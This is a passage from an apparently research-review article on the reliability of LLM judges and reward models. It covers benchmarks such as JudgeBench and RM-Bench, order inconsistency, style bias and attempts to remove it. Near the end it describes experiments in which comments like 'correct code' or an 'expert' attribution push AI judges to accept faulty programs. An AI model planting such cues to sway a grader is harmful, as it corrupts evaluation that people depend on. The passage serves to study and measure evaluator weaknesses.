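| ChatEval (multi-agent) | 32.5 | 31.6 | 44.6 | 31.0 | 34.0 |
| JudgeLM-7B (fine-tuned) | 23.4 | 29.6 | 32.1 | 11.9 | 25.1 |
| Skywork Critic 70B (fine-tuned) | 55.8 | 55.1 | 73.2 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |

With the plain prompt, the judge had to give only a verdict. With the fuller prompt, from Arena-Hard, it had to write its own answer first, then compare the two answers with its own and correct any mistakes. The fuller prompt raised GPT-4o's score by less than six points.

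Most fine-tuned judges did far worse, scoring between 13% and 40%. The exceptions were two judges from the developer Skywork, which scored 53% and 57%. The low scores have several causes besides missed errors. PandaLM, the lowest scorer, declared a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts. It and the JudgeLM models could process only 2,048 tokens, so the team cut off the beginnings of long answers. One version of another judge, Prometheus 2, gave no usable verdict about a third of the time, with replies such as "10/10".

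ChatEval, in which two copies of GPT-4o discuss the answers before scoring them, did much worse than GPT-4o alone. Its standard instructions may be part of the reason. They tell one copy to act as a member of the public who is "interested in the story" and the other to check for fluent writing and clear sentences, which is poor guidance for finding a mistake in a proof.

The five reward models scored between 59% and 64%. One built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62%, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored 41% as a prompted judge. Tan and colleagues conclude that a specialized judge built from a weak model can grade a stronger one. That may be true, but part of the gap comes from the scoring rule, which penalizes only the prompted judge for inconsistency. On coding, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%, no better than guessing.

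### How much of the failure is inconsistency

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) analyzed JudgeBench's published verdicts and found that reward models were consistent on 99–100% of pairs. Language model judges ranged from 40% for JudgeLM-7B to 85% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

The two Skywork judges give the clearest breakdown because they never declared a tie or gave an unusable verdict. The smaller one chose the right answer in both orders on 53% of pairs, changed its choice when the order was reversed on 19%, and chose the wrong answer both times on 28%. For the larger one, the figures were 57%, 18% and 24%. Inconsistency therefore accounts for about two fifths of their failures, and a consistent preference for the wrong answer accounts for the rest.

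Inconsistency was a bigger problem for some weaker judges. JudgeLM-7B scored 25% and gave inconsistent verdicts on 60% of pairs, which is not far from random guessing. GPT-4o-mini also seems to have failed mostly through inconsistency. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in spring 2026 with extended reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. GPT-4o-mini was right on 67.6% of JudgeBench pairs in a single order, and reversing the order changed its verdict on 38.0%. The formula above gives a score of 48.6%, close to the 50.0% that Tan and colleagues measured. On these figures, GPT-4o-mini was wrong in both orders on only about 13% of pairs, so inconsistency accounts for roughly three quarters of its failures. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different prompts and the 67.6% leaves out ties.

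However, inconsistency is unlikely to be the whole problem for any of these judges. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench and found that they were right on only 60–69% of the pairs where the order of the answers didn't change the verdict. On the pairs where it did, they were right 47–51% of the time in the first order tested.

A judge that changes its verdict when the answers are reversed may also have failed to find the error. If it had found a decisive mistake in one answer, it would have a reason to reject that answer in either position, but if it found nothing, the order can easily sway it. The same judges tend to be less consistent on harder material. Norman and colleagues tested 17 judges and found that reversing the order changed the verdict an average of 9.9% of the time on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%.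 Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, were more consistent there, with rates falling from just under 4% to about 2%.

Making a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When Zheng and colleagues added example judgments to GPT-4's prompt in 2023, its consistency on near-identical answers rose from 65% to 77.5%, but it agreed with people about as often as before. The examples also made GPT-3.5 more consistent, but shifted its bias from the first answer shown to the second.

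Running a judge repeatedly with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal whether its verdicts depend on that order. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, repeated its verdicts with a reliability of 0.979, where 1 is perfect agreement, but reversing the order changed its verdict on 37% of pairs.

### The same judges on easier benchmarks

Tan and colleagues also ran five judges on earlier benchmarks, using the fuller prompt and the same scoring rule. FairEval, LLMEval² and MT-Bench compare a judge's verdicts with human preferences about chatbot answers. LLMBar tests whether a judge can identify the answer that follows the instruction, with one natural set and one deliberately misleading set. The table gives the percentage of pairs each judge got right.

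| Judge | FairEval | LLMEval² | MT-Bench | LLMBar, natural | LLMBar, misleading | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2 | 66.5 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 72.2 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 68.2 | 67.0 | 79.5 | 91.0 | 70.7 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 64.5 | 79.0 | 84.0 | 61.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0 | 56.5 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 41.9 | 40.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.9 | 48.5 | 69.0 | 66.0 | 37.9 | 33.1 |

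Every judge scored lowest on JudgeBench, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score there was less than one point below its FairEval score. Similar scores on these two benchmarks can have different causes. A judge may lose points on FairEval because people disagree about which chat answer is better, but on JudgeBench only one answer matches the key.

Judges with similar scores on MT-Bench can also differ widely on JudgeBench. Llama 3.1 70B came within a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MT-Bench but was 12 points behind on JudgeBench. The pattern is even clearer among the newer judges that Norman and colleagues tested. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the label, leaving out ties. It doesn't require the judge to be right with the answers in both orders, so the JudgeBench figures are higher than they would be under the benchmark's original rule.

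| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |

These five judges score within two points of each other on MT-Bench but are 30 points apart on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 agree with people almost equally often on MT-Bench, yet on JudgeBench's hard questions Llama missed a third of the right answers and Claude missed fewer than one in twenty. Human voters also disagree with each other on many MT-Bench pairs, which limits how much higher a better judge can score there.

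The best 2026 scores also show that the 2024 results no longer describe the strongest judges. Some of the improvement was to be expected, because JudgeBench consists of questions that were hard for GPT-4o, and newer models can answer more of them. But the older and smaller judges in the 2026 study still did poorly.

Tests of reasoning can also be too easy. RewardBench, a popular benchmark for reward models, includes pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions and pairs of working and faulty programs. The best model scored up to 97% on these, whereas top reward models reached only 64% on the new and harder pairs in JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues suspect that developers had trained reward models on some of the same data as RewardBench, because a collection that supplies its mathematics pairs is widely used for training, but they didn't test this.

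### Why these failures are mostly missed errors

GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair of the main set, so the two generally share a vocabulary, layout and tone. They also average nearly the same length, at 562 tokens for the right answers and 561 for the wrong ones. So a preference for long answers or for one model's way of writing can't explain why judges did so badly.

Even when the averages are equal, the two answers in a pair may differ in style. One may be tidier or sound more confident, and a judge that finds no error may choose it for that reason. This could explain some of the cases in which a judge chose the wrong answer in both orders. But such a small difference is unlikely to outweigh an error the judge has found, so in most of these cases the judge probably missed the mistake or checked the answer and wrongly concluded that it was right.

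A high score on JudgeBench doesn't show that a judge is free of style bias, because the benchmark excludes by design the large differences in presentation that would trigger such a bias.

### Pairs written by another model

The benchmark might be unfairly hard for GPT-4o as a judge, because it uses questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently. To check, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs the same way, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the answers.

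| Judge | Pairs by GPT-4o | Pairs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 32.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by almost 20 points when it judged its own answers, and GPT-4o overtook it. The second set contains a larger share of knowledge questions, but that would have lowered Claude's overall score by only about half a point if its score in each category had stayed the same.

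GPT-4o did slightly worse on Claude's pairs than on its own, even though its own should have been harder for it. Tan and colleagues attribute this to Claude's better reasoning, which would make its wrong answers harder to tell from its right ones. All five judges scored lower on Claude's pairs, which fits that explanation. Neither set allows a fair comparison between the model that wrote it and the other judges. A model may be an especially poor judge of its own answers to questions it gets right only some of the time.

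### Small numbers and lucky guesses

With 350 pairs, a score of 56.6% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. For the 42 coding pairs, the margin is about 15 points, so most differences between judges on coding could be due to chance. The overall ranking of the judges seems more reliable. When Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge category from 154 to 770 pairs, six judges kept the same ranking, although their scores moved by up to about 4 points.

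An answer key covers only the final answer, and GPT-4o was instructed to take its best guess if it couldn't work out the answer, so some answers that count as right may rest on faulty reasoning. The selection method may favour such cases. A model that guessed at random among ten options, five times per question, would be right at least once on 41% of questions, and nearly all of those questions would qualify as having mixed results. GPT-4o rarely guesses at random, but lucky guesses are most likely on the questions it answers inconsistently. The problem is smaller for coding, since a program seldom passes its tests by luck.

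When a response reaches the right answer by a lucky guess, its reasoning may be no better than the wrong response's. A judge that checked both arguments could find serious flaws in each and get no credit, while a judge that solved the question itself and compared the answer letters would get it right. A high score on JudgeBench shows that a judge can recognize the right conclusion, but not necessarily that it can check an argument.

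## When the wrong answer is the better presented one

JudgeBench keeps the style of the two answers similar, so the verdict should depend only on the error. In ordinary use, the wrong answer may be the longer or tidier one. A judge then has to notice the mistake and give it more weight than the presentation. *RM-Bench*, a benchmark for reward models, tests both abilities together by pairing right and wrong answers in every combination of three styles.

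### Three styles and nine pairings

GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the answers. For chat, the team had GPT-4o answer factual questions from AlpacaEval, then used 23 examples of corrupted sentences to show it how to insert a factual error into each answer. Annotators checked that the original was correct and the altered version wasn't. For mathematics and code, the team picked one right and one wrong answer from GPT-4o's repeated attempts at each question, much as in JudgeBench. A fourth domain, safety, tests whether a reward model scores refusals higher when a request is harmful, and helpful replies higher when a request only sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

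GPT-4o's original answers were long and full of markdown. The team had it strip the markdown to make a detailed plain version, then summarize that to make a concise one. Each question therefore has three right and three wrong answers, which make nine pairings:

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer concise** | normal | hard | hard |
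| **Right answer detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right answer detailed, with markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

The score for each level is the average over its three pairings. A reward model that responded only to substance would score about the same on all three levels, while one that responded only to length and formatting would score 100% on easy pairs, about 50% on normal pairs and 0% on hard pairs.

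One question is about what happened to Schrödinger's cat, which in a thought experiment is both alive and dead until someone opens its box. The experiment illustrates quantum superposition. A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". It gave 4.66 to the wrong sentence with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The error lowered the score by 0.01, and the extra clause raised it by 0.19. Under the standard formula for reward models, these scores predict that people would prefer the correct answer to the short wrong one 50% of the time, and to the long wrong one 46% of the time.

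### The 2024 results

The best of nearly 40 reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard pairs. Its score on hard pairs was worse than guessing, even with safety pairs raising the average. The model got more than 90% of the hard safety pairs right, but only 33.9% of the hard pairs in chat, 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

Another reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena votes, responded almost only to style. It scored 87.0% on easy pairs, 54.2% on normal pairs and 15.5% on hard pairs. Models with the same 13B base but other training data scored from 24% to 50% on hard pairs, so the arena votes probably explain much of the lower score.

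Giving correctness its own score did not solve the problem. Nvidia's very large Nemotron-4-340B-Reward model rates correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness ratings clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones only in safety. In mathematics and code, the ratings of right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

The team also tested whether these scores matter for training. They compared the RM-Bench scores of four reward models with how well the policy models trained with them did on mathematics, code and safety tests. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only four reward models and the team used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code.

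### Whether the gap is wider on technical questions

If style misleads reward models more when the content is technical, their accuracy should drop more from easy to hard pairs in mathematics and code than in chat. Based on the benchmark's detailed results, the table gives the drop in percentage points for the five models with the best overall scores, and the average for the top ten.

| Reward model | Chat | Mathematics | Code |
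|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 59 | 45 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 47 | 37 | 33 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 34 | 33 | 20 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 55 | 25 | 52 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 69 | −3 | 39 |
| Average of the top ten | 60 | 28 | 36 |

The gap doesn't widen. All ten models had their largest drop in chat. What does get worse on technical questions is accuracy when both answers have the same style, as the averages for the same ten models show:

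| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 92.3% | 75.7% | 32.6% |
| Mathematics | 75.1% | 64.5% | 47.3% |
| Code | 72.2% | 55.3% | 36.5% |

On code, the ten models were barely better than guessing even with style equal.

The gap is probably large in chat because the two styles in a "hard" pair differ far more in length there. The right answers in chat average 40 tokens in the concise version and 423 in the markdown version. The averages are 319 and 720 tokens in mathematics, and 503 and 664 in code. The difference is smallest in code because a programming answer is mostly code, which a summary can't shorten much.

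### How a constant style pull can do more damage

A simple model shows what would happen if the style differences were equally large everywhere. The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose the log-odds that a judge picks the right answer are the sum of two parts. One is a substance signal $s$, which is large when the judge clearly detects the error. The other is a style pull $b$, which helps when the right answer has the richer style and hurts when the wrong answer does:

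$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{1-P(\text{right})}=\begin{cases}s+b & \text{style favours the right answer}\\ s & \text{style is equal}\\ s-b & \text{style favours the wrong answer}\end{cases}$$

With a style pull of 1 throughout, the judge's accuracy would be:

| Question | Substance signal | Style helps | Style is equal | Style hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy chat question | 3 | 98% | 95% | 88% |
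| Hard reasoning question | 0.3 | 79% | 57% | 33% |

The gap between the best and worst case is 10 points on the chat question and 45 on the reasoning question, although the pull of style is the same. In general, the gap is

$$\frac{\sinh b}{\cosh s+\cosh b}$$

which is largest when the signal is zero and shrinks as the signal grows. Accuracy on hard pairs falls below 50% as soon as the pull exceeds the signal. A judge can therefore be no fonder of headings in a proof than in a travel post and still fall for them more often in the proof, because it has less evidence to set against them.

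The same formula gives rough values for a real reward model. The log-odds of Skywork's accuracy on normal pairs give a substance signal of 1.4 in chat, 0.7 in mathematics and 0.3 in code. Half the difference between its log-odds on easy and hard pairs gives a style pull of 1.8, 1.4 and 1.0 respectively. From chat to code, the pull fell by less than half, but the signal fell by four fifths. If the pull in chat had been 1.0, as in code, the accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs in chat would have been about 31 points instead of 61, narrower than the 45 points in code. So RM-Bench is consistent with the idea that weak error detection makes style more dangerous, but the raw gaps don't show it.

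The calculation treats all questions in a domain as equally hard, which they aren't. Style's effect on a model can also vary by domain. InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 65%, 68% and 67% on the three levels in mathematics, so style hardly affected it there, but it scored 92%, 73% and 24% in chat. A few models show the opposite effect. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct did better on hard pairs (69.4%) than on easy ones (57.5%), which suggests that it prefers plain answers.

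### What rewriting does to the content

These results assume that the three versions of an answer differ only in style. That is hard to believe for the chat answers, because cutting 423 tokens to 40 removes useful content. Some readers would rather have a page of good information with one wrong term than a single correct sentence. If correctness comes first, as Tan and colleagues propose, the correct sentence is still the better answer. But reward models learn from recorded preferences, which don't follow that rule, so part of the gap in chat may reflect the value of the missing content.

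Removing only the markdown is a much safer edit. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of answers that differed only in markdown. They checked 50 of the pairs by hand and found that the edit had preserved the content.

A different objection in mathematics is that length may carry real evidence, because a longer solution shows more steps that a judge can check. Sometimes that evidence counts against the wrong answer. One RM-Bench question asks for which values of $x$ the function $\tan(\arccos(x^2))$ is defined. The tangent is undefined at $\pi/2$, and $\arccos(x^2)$ equals $\pi/2$ when $x=0$, so the answer is every number from −1 to 1 except 0. The wrong answer excludes 1 instead. Its concise version only states that $x^2$ can't be 1. The detailed version adds that $\arccos(1)=0$ and $\arccos(0)=\pi/2$, which shows that the number to exclude is 0.

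A coding question about rounding works the same way. The detailed wrong answer falsely claims that Python's rounding function rounds halves away from zero, while the concise wrong answer leaves that claim out. On questions like these, a careful judge should find the hard pairs easier than the normal pairs, in which both answers are concise.

The objection is stronger for the right answer, because a concise right answer may omit the steps a judge needs to confirm it. A judge that can't solve the problem has some reason to trust an answer that shows its work over one that doesn't. But that is a reason to read the steps, and a judge that read them and could follow them would be right more than 28% of the time.

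### When the user asks for a style

RM-Bench treats style as a distraction, but users sometimes request a particular style, and a good reward model should account for that. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested this with 1,097 sets of four answers to the same question. The answers differ in formality, conciseness, technical level, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model wrote a request that only that answer fits. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery fits a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one fits a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. For mathematics and code, the researchers checked the answers against the known solution or by running the program, so correctness shouldn't affect the choice.

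The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, chose the better fitting of two answers 73.1% of the time in chat, 67.7% in creative writing and 65.9% in reasoning. When choosing the best of all four answers, where guessing would score 25%, it was right 56.1% of the time in chat and 42.0% in reasoning. Reasoning was also the worst domain for the other leading models of this type. Generative models more often did worst in creative writing.

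Zhou and Li suggest that derivations and explanations of code leave less room for stylistic variation, so differences in style are harder to detect. This fits the small differences in length between RM-Bench's code answers. A low score on technical material also doesn't always come from missed errors, since the answers Zhou and Li tested had none.

A model can also respond to style inappropriately. For example, it can consistently favor long answers, even when the user asks for a short one. When the same request was worded in three equivalent ways, even the best model ranked the four answers identically in only 58% of cases.

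### Scores in 2026

The strongest reward models now do far better on RM-Bench. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reproduces the results of the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers used people and AI models to curate tens of millions of preference pairs. The best version scores 97.6% on easy pairs, 96.9% on normal and 93.5% on hard. Because the four domains count equally, an average of 93.5% means it got at least 74% of hard pairs right in every domain. Both this version and the 2024 Skywork model, which scored 46.6% on hard pairs, were built on Llama 3.1 8B, so the earlier failures don't show that a model of this size can't do the task.

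Larger models do perform better when the training recipe stays the same, especially on hard pairs. Within the same series, the versions built on Qwen3 improved from 54.8% to 70.1% on hard pairs as they grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They improved only from 90.3% to 91.9% on easy pairs, where even a small model can pick the better answer by its style.

Few models have results broken down by domain. The table's results for the first two models come from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), and those for the next three come from *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The table also includes the 2024 leader for comparison. Each figure averages the three levels.

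| Model | Kind | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Overall, with safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | Generative reward model | 76.4 | 94.1 | 77.0 | 85.0 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | Generative reward model | 75.3 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 79.1 |
| STEP-GRM-Qwen3-8B | Generative reward model | 71.2 | 73.4 | 64.2 | 75.7 |
| JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B | Generative reward model | 54.2 | 86.4 | 65.5 | 74.4 |
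| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Prompted judge | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 72.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 70.1 |

The 2024 leader did worse on mathematics than on chat, but all four generative reward models do better on mathematics. Their written analysis probably helps more with a calculation than with a fact they haven't learned. They still do much worse on code than on mathematics.

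A high score on RM-Bench doesn't guarantee a high score on other tests. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that another version of Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 92.8% on RM-Bench but only 80.0% on JudgeBench. The version built on Qwen3 8B scored ten points lower on RM-Bench but was slightly better at matching requested styles in Zhou and Li's test.

### Removing the style pull from a reward model

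Unlike style control by regression, two 2026 methods try to change the reward model itself.

Sun and colleagues reduced the bias toward markdown without retraining the reward models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. With their 500 pairs, they looked for features that responded strongly and consistently to markdown, and found most of them in the first few layers of the network. They then set the ten best candidates to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. Across six reward models, accuracy on hard pairs rose by 7.3 points on average, while accuracy on easy pairs fell by 5.1 and on normal pairs by 1.0. A cruder method, which subtracted the average difference in activity between markdown and plain text, left overall accuracy between 48% and 60% because it also removed information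 about content.

Wang and colleagues changed the training data instead. For each of 74,508 preference pairs, they estimated how giving that pair more weight would change the model's errors on easy, normal and hard RM-Bench questions. They then computed weights that should make the model worse on easy questions and better on hard ones, and retrained it. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, so they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs.

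The retrained model, based on Gemma 2 9B, improved from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy ones. The effect varied greatly by domain:

| Domain | Easy, before and after | Normal, before and after | Hard, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |

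In chat, the retrained model did equally well on easy and hard pairs, so the richer style no longer gave an advantage. Retraining changed nothing in code. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the result. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

The retraining also reduced accuracy where length was a legitimate clue. When a harmless request sounds dangerous, the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is often a short refusal. Accuracy on easy pairs of this kind fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer was preferred to a short refusal. Restoring those pairs to their normal weight recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy and preserved the gain on hard pairs.

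Wang and colleagues then tried separate targets for each domain. That raised accuracy on hard mathematics pairs to 44.1%, but accuracy on normal pairs was 58.8%, slightly lower than before retraining. Neither version got noticeably better at finding mathematical errors when style was equal. In the invented example, removing the style pull would raise the judge's accuracy on the hard reasoning question from 33% to 57%, while raising the substance signal to 3 would raise it to 88% even with the pull in place. For code, accuracy on normal pairs stayed between 52% and 53% throughout, so a reward model with no style pull would still be close to guessing.

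## What sways judges of mathematics, code and explained answers

RM-Bench varies length and markdown, which can differ in any kind of answer. Technical answers also have their own features that don't affect correctness, such as a program's variable names and comments, the wording of a derivation, or a paragraph of explanation attached to a one-word answer. Several studies have tried to measure how much these features sway a judge. The studies on mathematics came first and are the hardest to interpret.

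### Judges favour the stronger model's solutions

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, had eight open models solve mathematics problems and then judge pairs of the solutions. Four were large (Qwen 2 72B, Llama 3 70B, Yi 1.5 34B and Mixtral 8x7B), and four had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice questions). The judge had to pick the correct solution from each pair and could not declare a tie. It saw each pair in both orders, and the team averaged the two results, so a judge that changed its verdict when the order changed earned half credit for that pair, instead of the zero it would get on JudgeBench.

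Raw success rates are misleading because the judge's choice affects the result only when exactly one of the two solutions is right. Qwen 2 72B picked a right answer in only 30% of MATH comparisons, largely because both solutions were so often wrong. When exactly one was right, it chose that one 80% of the time. The table gives the percentage of right choices on such pairs.

| Judge | AQUA-RAT | GSM8K | MATH |
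|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 72B | 73.1 | 85.7 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.6 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 68.7 | 76.8 | 71.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63.3 | 65.0 | 61.0 |
| Average of the four small models | 54.4 | 56.8 | 55.0 |

The large judges' accuracy on split pairs depended heavily on which model had written the right solution. For each pair of models, the team subtracted the overall accuracy of the model that was wrong from that of the model that was right. This gap explained more than 69% of the variation in a judge's accuracy. When the usually weaker model was right, making the gap negative, judges tended to choose the stronger model's wrong solution.

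Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly. That is plausible, but at least three other things would produce the same pattern. A stronger model's mistakes may be subtler, as Tan and colleagues argued about Claude's wrong answers on JudgeBench. When a question is hard enough that a strong model gets it wrong, the judge may well make the same mistake. And a weak model that is right where a strong one is wrong may have been lucky, especially on multiple-choice questions, in which case its working really is worse.

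Whatever its cause, the preference harms rankings less than individual choices. A judge that always chose the stronger model's solution would rank any two models correctly, but its choices would never do better than the stronger model alone. The large judges came close to this, nearly always choosing more solutions from the better model, and only Qwen 2 72B's choices reliably beat the better model alone.

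### What it means that verdicts are predictable

Stephan and colleagues looked for the influence of wording by training two programs to predict the four large judges' verdicts. A random forest, which combines many simple decision rules, used only the words in the two solutions and how distinctive they were. It predicted 59–61% of verdicts correctly, compared with about half for guessing. RoBERTa, a small language model given the same text as the judge, predicted 64–68%.

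Verdicts correlate with wording to some extent, but this doesn't show that wording influenced them, because wording also identifies the author, and some authors are right more often. Suppose a strong model solves 80% of the questions and a weak one 40%, independently of each other. The strong model alone is right on 48% of questions (0.8 × 0.6) and the weak model alone on 8% (0.2 × 0.4). When only one model is right, a perfect judge that ignored style would choose the strong model 86% of the time. A program that recognized each model's typical phrases, but couldn't do mathematics, would predict 86% of these verdicts by always choosing the strong model.

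Style may also matter more than the two programs' modest success indicates, because a better predictor might find regularities that they missed.

### Swapped results and hidden numbers

As a more direct test, the team altered the solutions in two ways. First, they swapped the two solutions' final results and left the working unchanged. The judges still chose the same working in 71–79% of cases and switched to the other in 12–21%. In the rest they gave no usable verdict, sometimes apparently because they had noticed the tampering.

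Stephan and colleagues take this as evidence that judges rely heavily on writing style.

But staying with the same working can also be sensible. In the question about the train's average speed, the sound solution divides 180 km by 2.25 hours and the faulty one divides it by 2.15. After the swap, the sound working ends in 83.7 km/h and the faulty working in 80 km/h. A judge that had checked the steps would still prefer the sound working, even though its last line is now wrong. The swap shows that judges give more weight to the working than to the final line, but it can't show whether they are responding to the logic or the style, because the working contains both.

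In the second alteration, the team replaced every number with an X and told the judge to analyze only the reasoning. Among usable verdicts, Yi kept its original choice in 55% of cases and the other three judges in 67–68%. Random choices would match half the time. Hiding the numbers changed between about a third and 45% of each judge's verdicts, so the judges had been using them. The unchanged verdicts could be based on style, or on errors in logic that are visible without numbers, such as dividing where the problem calls for multiplication.

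The evidence from mathematics therefore leaves open whether wording influences judges strongly or weakly. It also comes from a single prompt and from models that newer ones surpassed long ago.

### Equivalent programs

Code allows a cleaner test, because a comment or a variable name can change without affecting what the program does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, used programs that people had submitted to beginners' contests on the website AtCoder. They took 200 problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect program per problem, and removed all existing comments. The judge was given the problem and one program, but no reference solution, and reasoned step by step before labelling the program correct or incorrect.

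The team then made six changes, one at a time:

- a comment reading "correct code"
- a comment saying that an expert wrote the program
- a comment saying that a beginner wrote it
- two or three comments that misdescribe what the code does
- random strings of 24 letters in place of the variable names
- an extra function that the program never uses

The two programs below, adapted from an example in the paper, are equivalent. Each should count the prime numbers up to 300, of which there are 62.

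```python
count = 0
for n in range(2, 301):
    if all(n % d for d in range(1, int(n**0.5) + 1)):
        count += 1
print(count)
```

```python
# An expert programmer wrote this code
xkqvbtzm = 0
for wjhrplcy in range(2, 301):
    if all(wjhrplcy % sdfnguoe for sdfnguoe in range(1, int(wjhrplcy**0.5) + 1)):
        xkqvbtzm += 1
print(xkqvbtzm)
```

Both programs print 0 because they start testing divisors at 1, which divides every number, so no number counts as prime. In the paper's example, the judge rejected a program with this mistake, then accepted the same program when a comment credited it to an expert.

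The next table shows how often three of the judges accepted Python programs. Each cell lists the percentage of correct programs accepted, then the percentage of incorrect programs accepted.

| Change | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 / 36.9 | 64.2 / 19.3 | 49.0 / 16.5 |
| "Correct code" | 92.2 / 49.0 | 82.8 / 34.7 | 83.3 / 41.9 |
| Expert author | 84.6 / 39.2 | 63.2 / 18.7 | 46.2 / 16.5 |
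| Random names | 87.3 / 44.6 | 73.0 / 31.0 | 50.0 / 18.1 |
| Unused function | 77.7 / 32.8 | 60.7 / 19.8 | 44.4 / 17.2 |
| Beginner author | 79.6 / 29.0 | 53.2 / 13.2 | 49.5 / 15.1 |
| Misleading comments | 60.5 / 17.5 | 48.7 / 14.5 | 24.5 / 7.0 |

The shares of correct and incorrect programs that a judge accepts mostly rise and fall together. A comment reading "correct code" made all three judges accept more programs of both kinds, and misleading comments made them accept fewer. The "correct code" comment raised Llama's overall accuracy from 66% to 71%, because without it Llama had rejected half of the correct programs. But Llama also accepted two and a half times as many incorrect ones.

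Across the study, misleading comments shifted accuracy on correct or incorrect programs by an average of 15.3 percentage points. The beginner comment shifted it by 5.6 points, random names by 4.3 and an unused function by 3.1. The expert comment usually had little effect, so the example with it shows a larger shift than is typical.

The judge's task was to decide whether the code did what the problem asked, so misleading comments should not have mattered, although a human reviewer might reasonably complain that they would confuse the next programmer. Concern for readability cannot justify the effect of the random names, which make a program harder to read but made judges more likely to accept it. When the team varied the names' length with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, single letters made it slightly stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and longer names had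 a larger effect.

Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may treat long names as a sign of sophistication. Alternatively, judges may find less to object to in code they can't easily follow, and accept it by default. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Padding programs with unused functions had a similar effect, but only in larger amounts. Adding one function did not shift verdicts in a consistent direction. Adding eight made the programs several times longer and raised Gemini's acceptance rate from 80% to 89% for correct programs and from 37% to 53% for incorrect ones.

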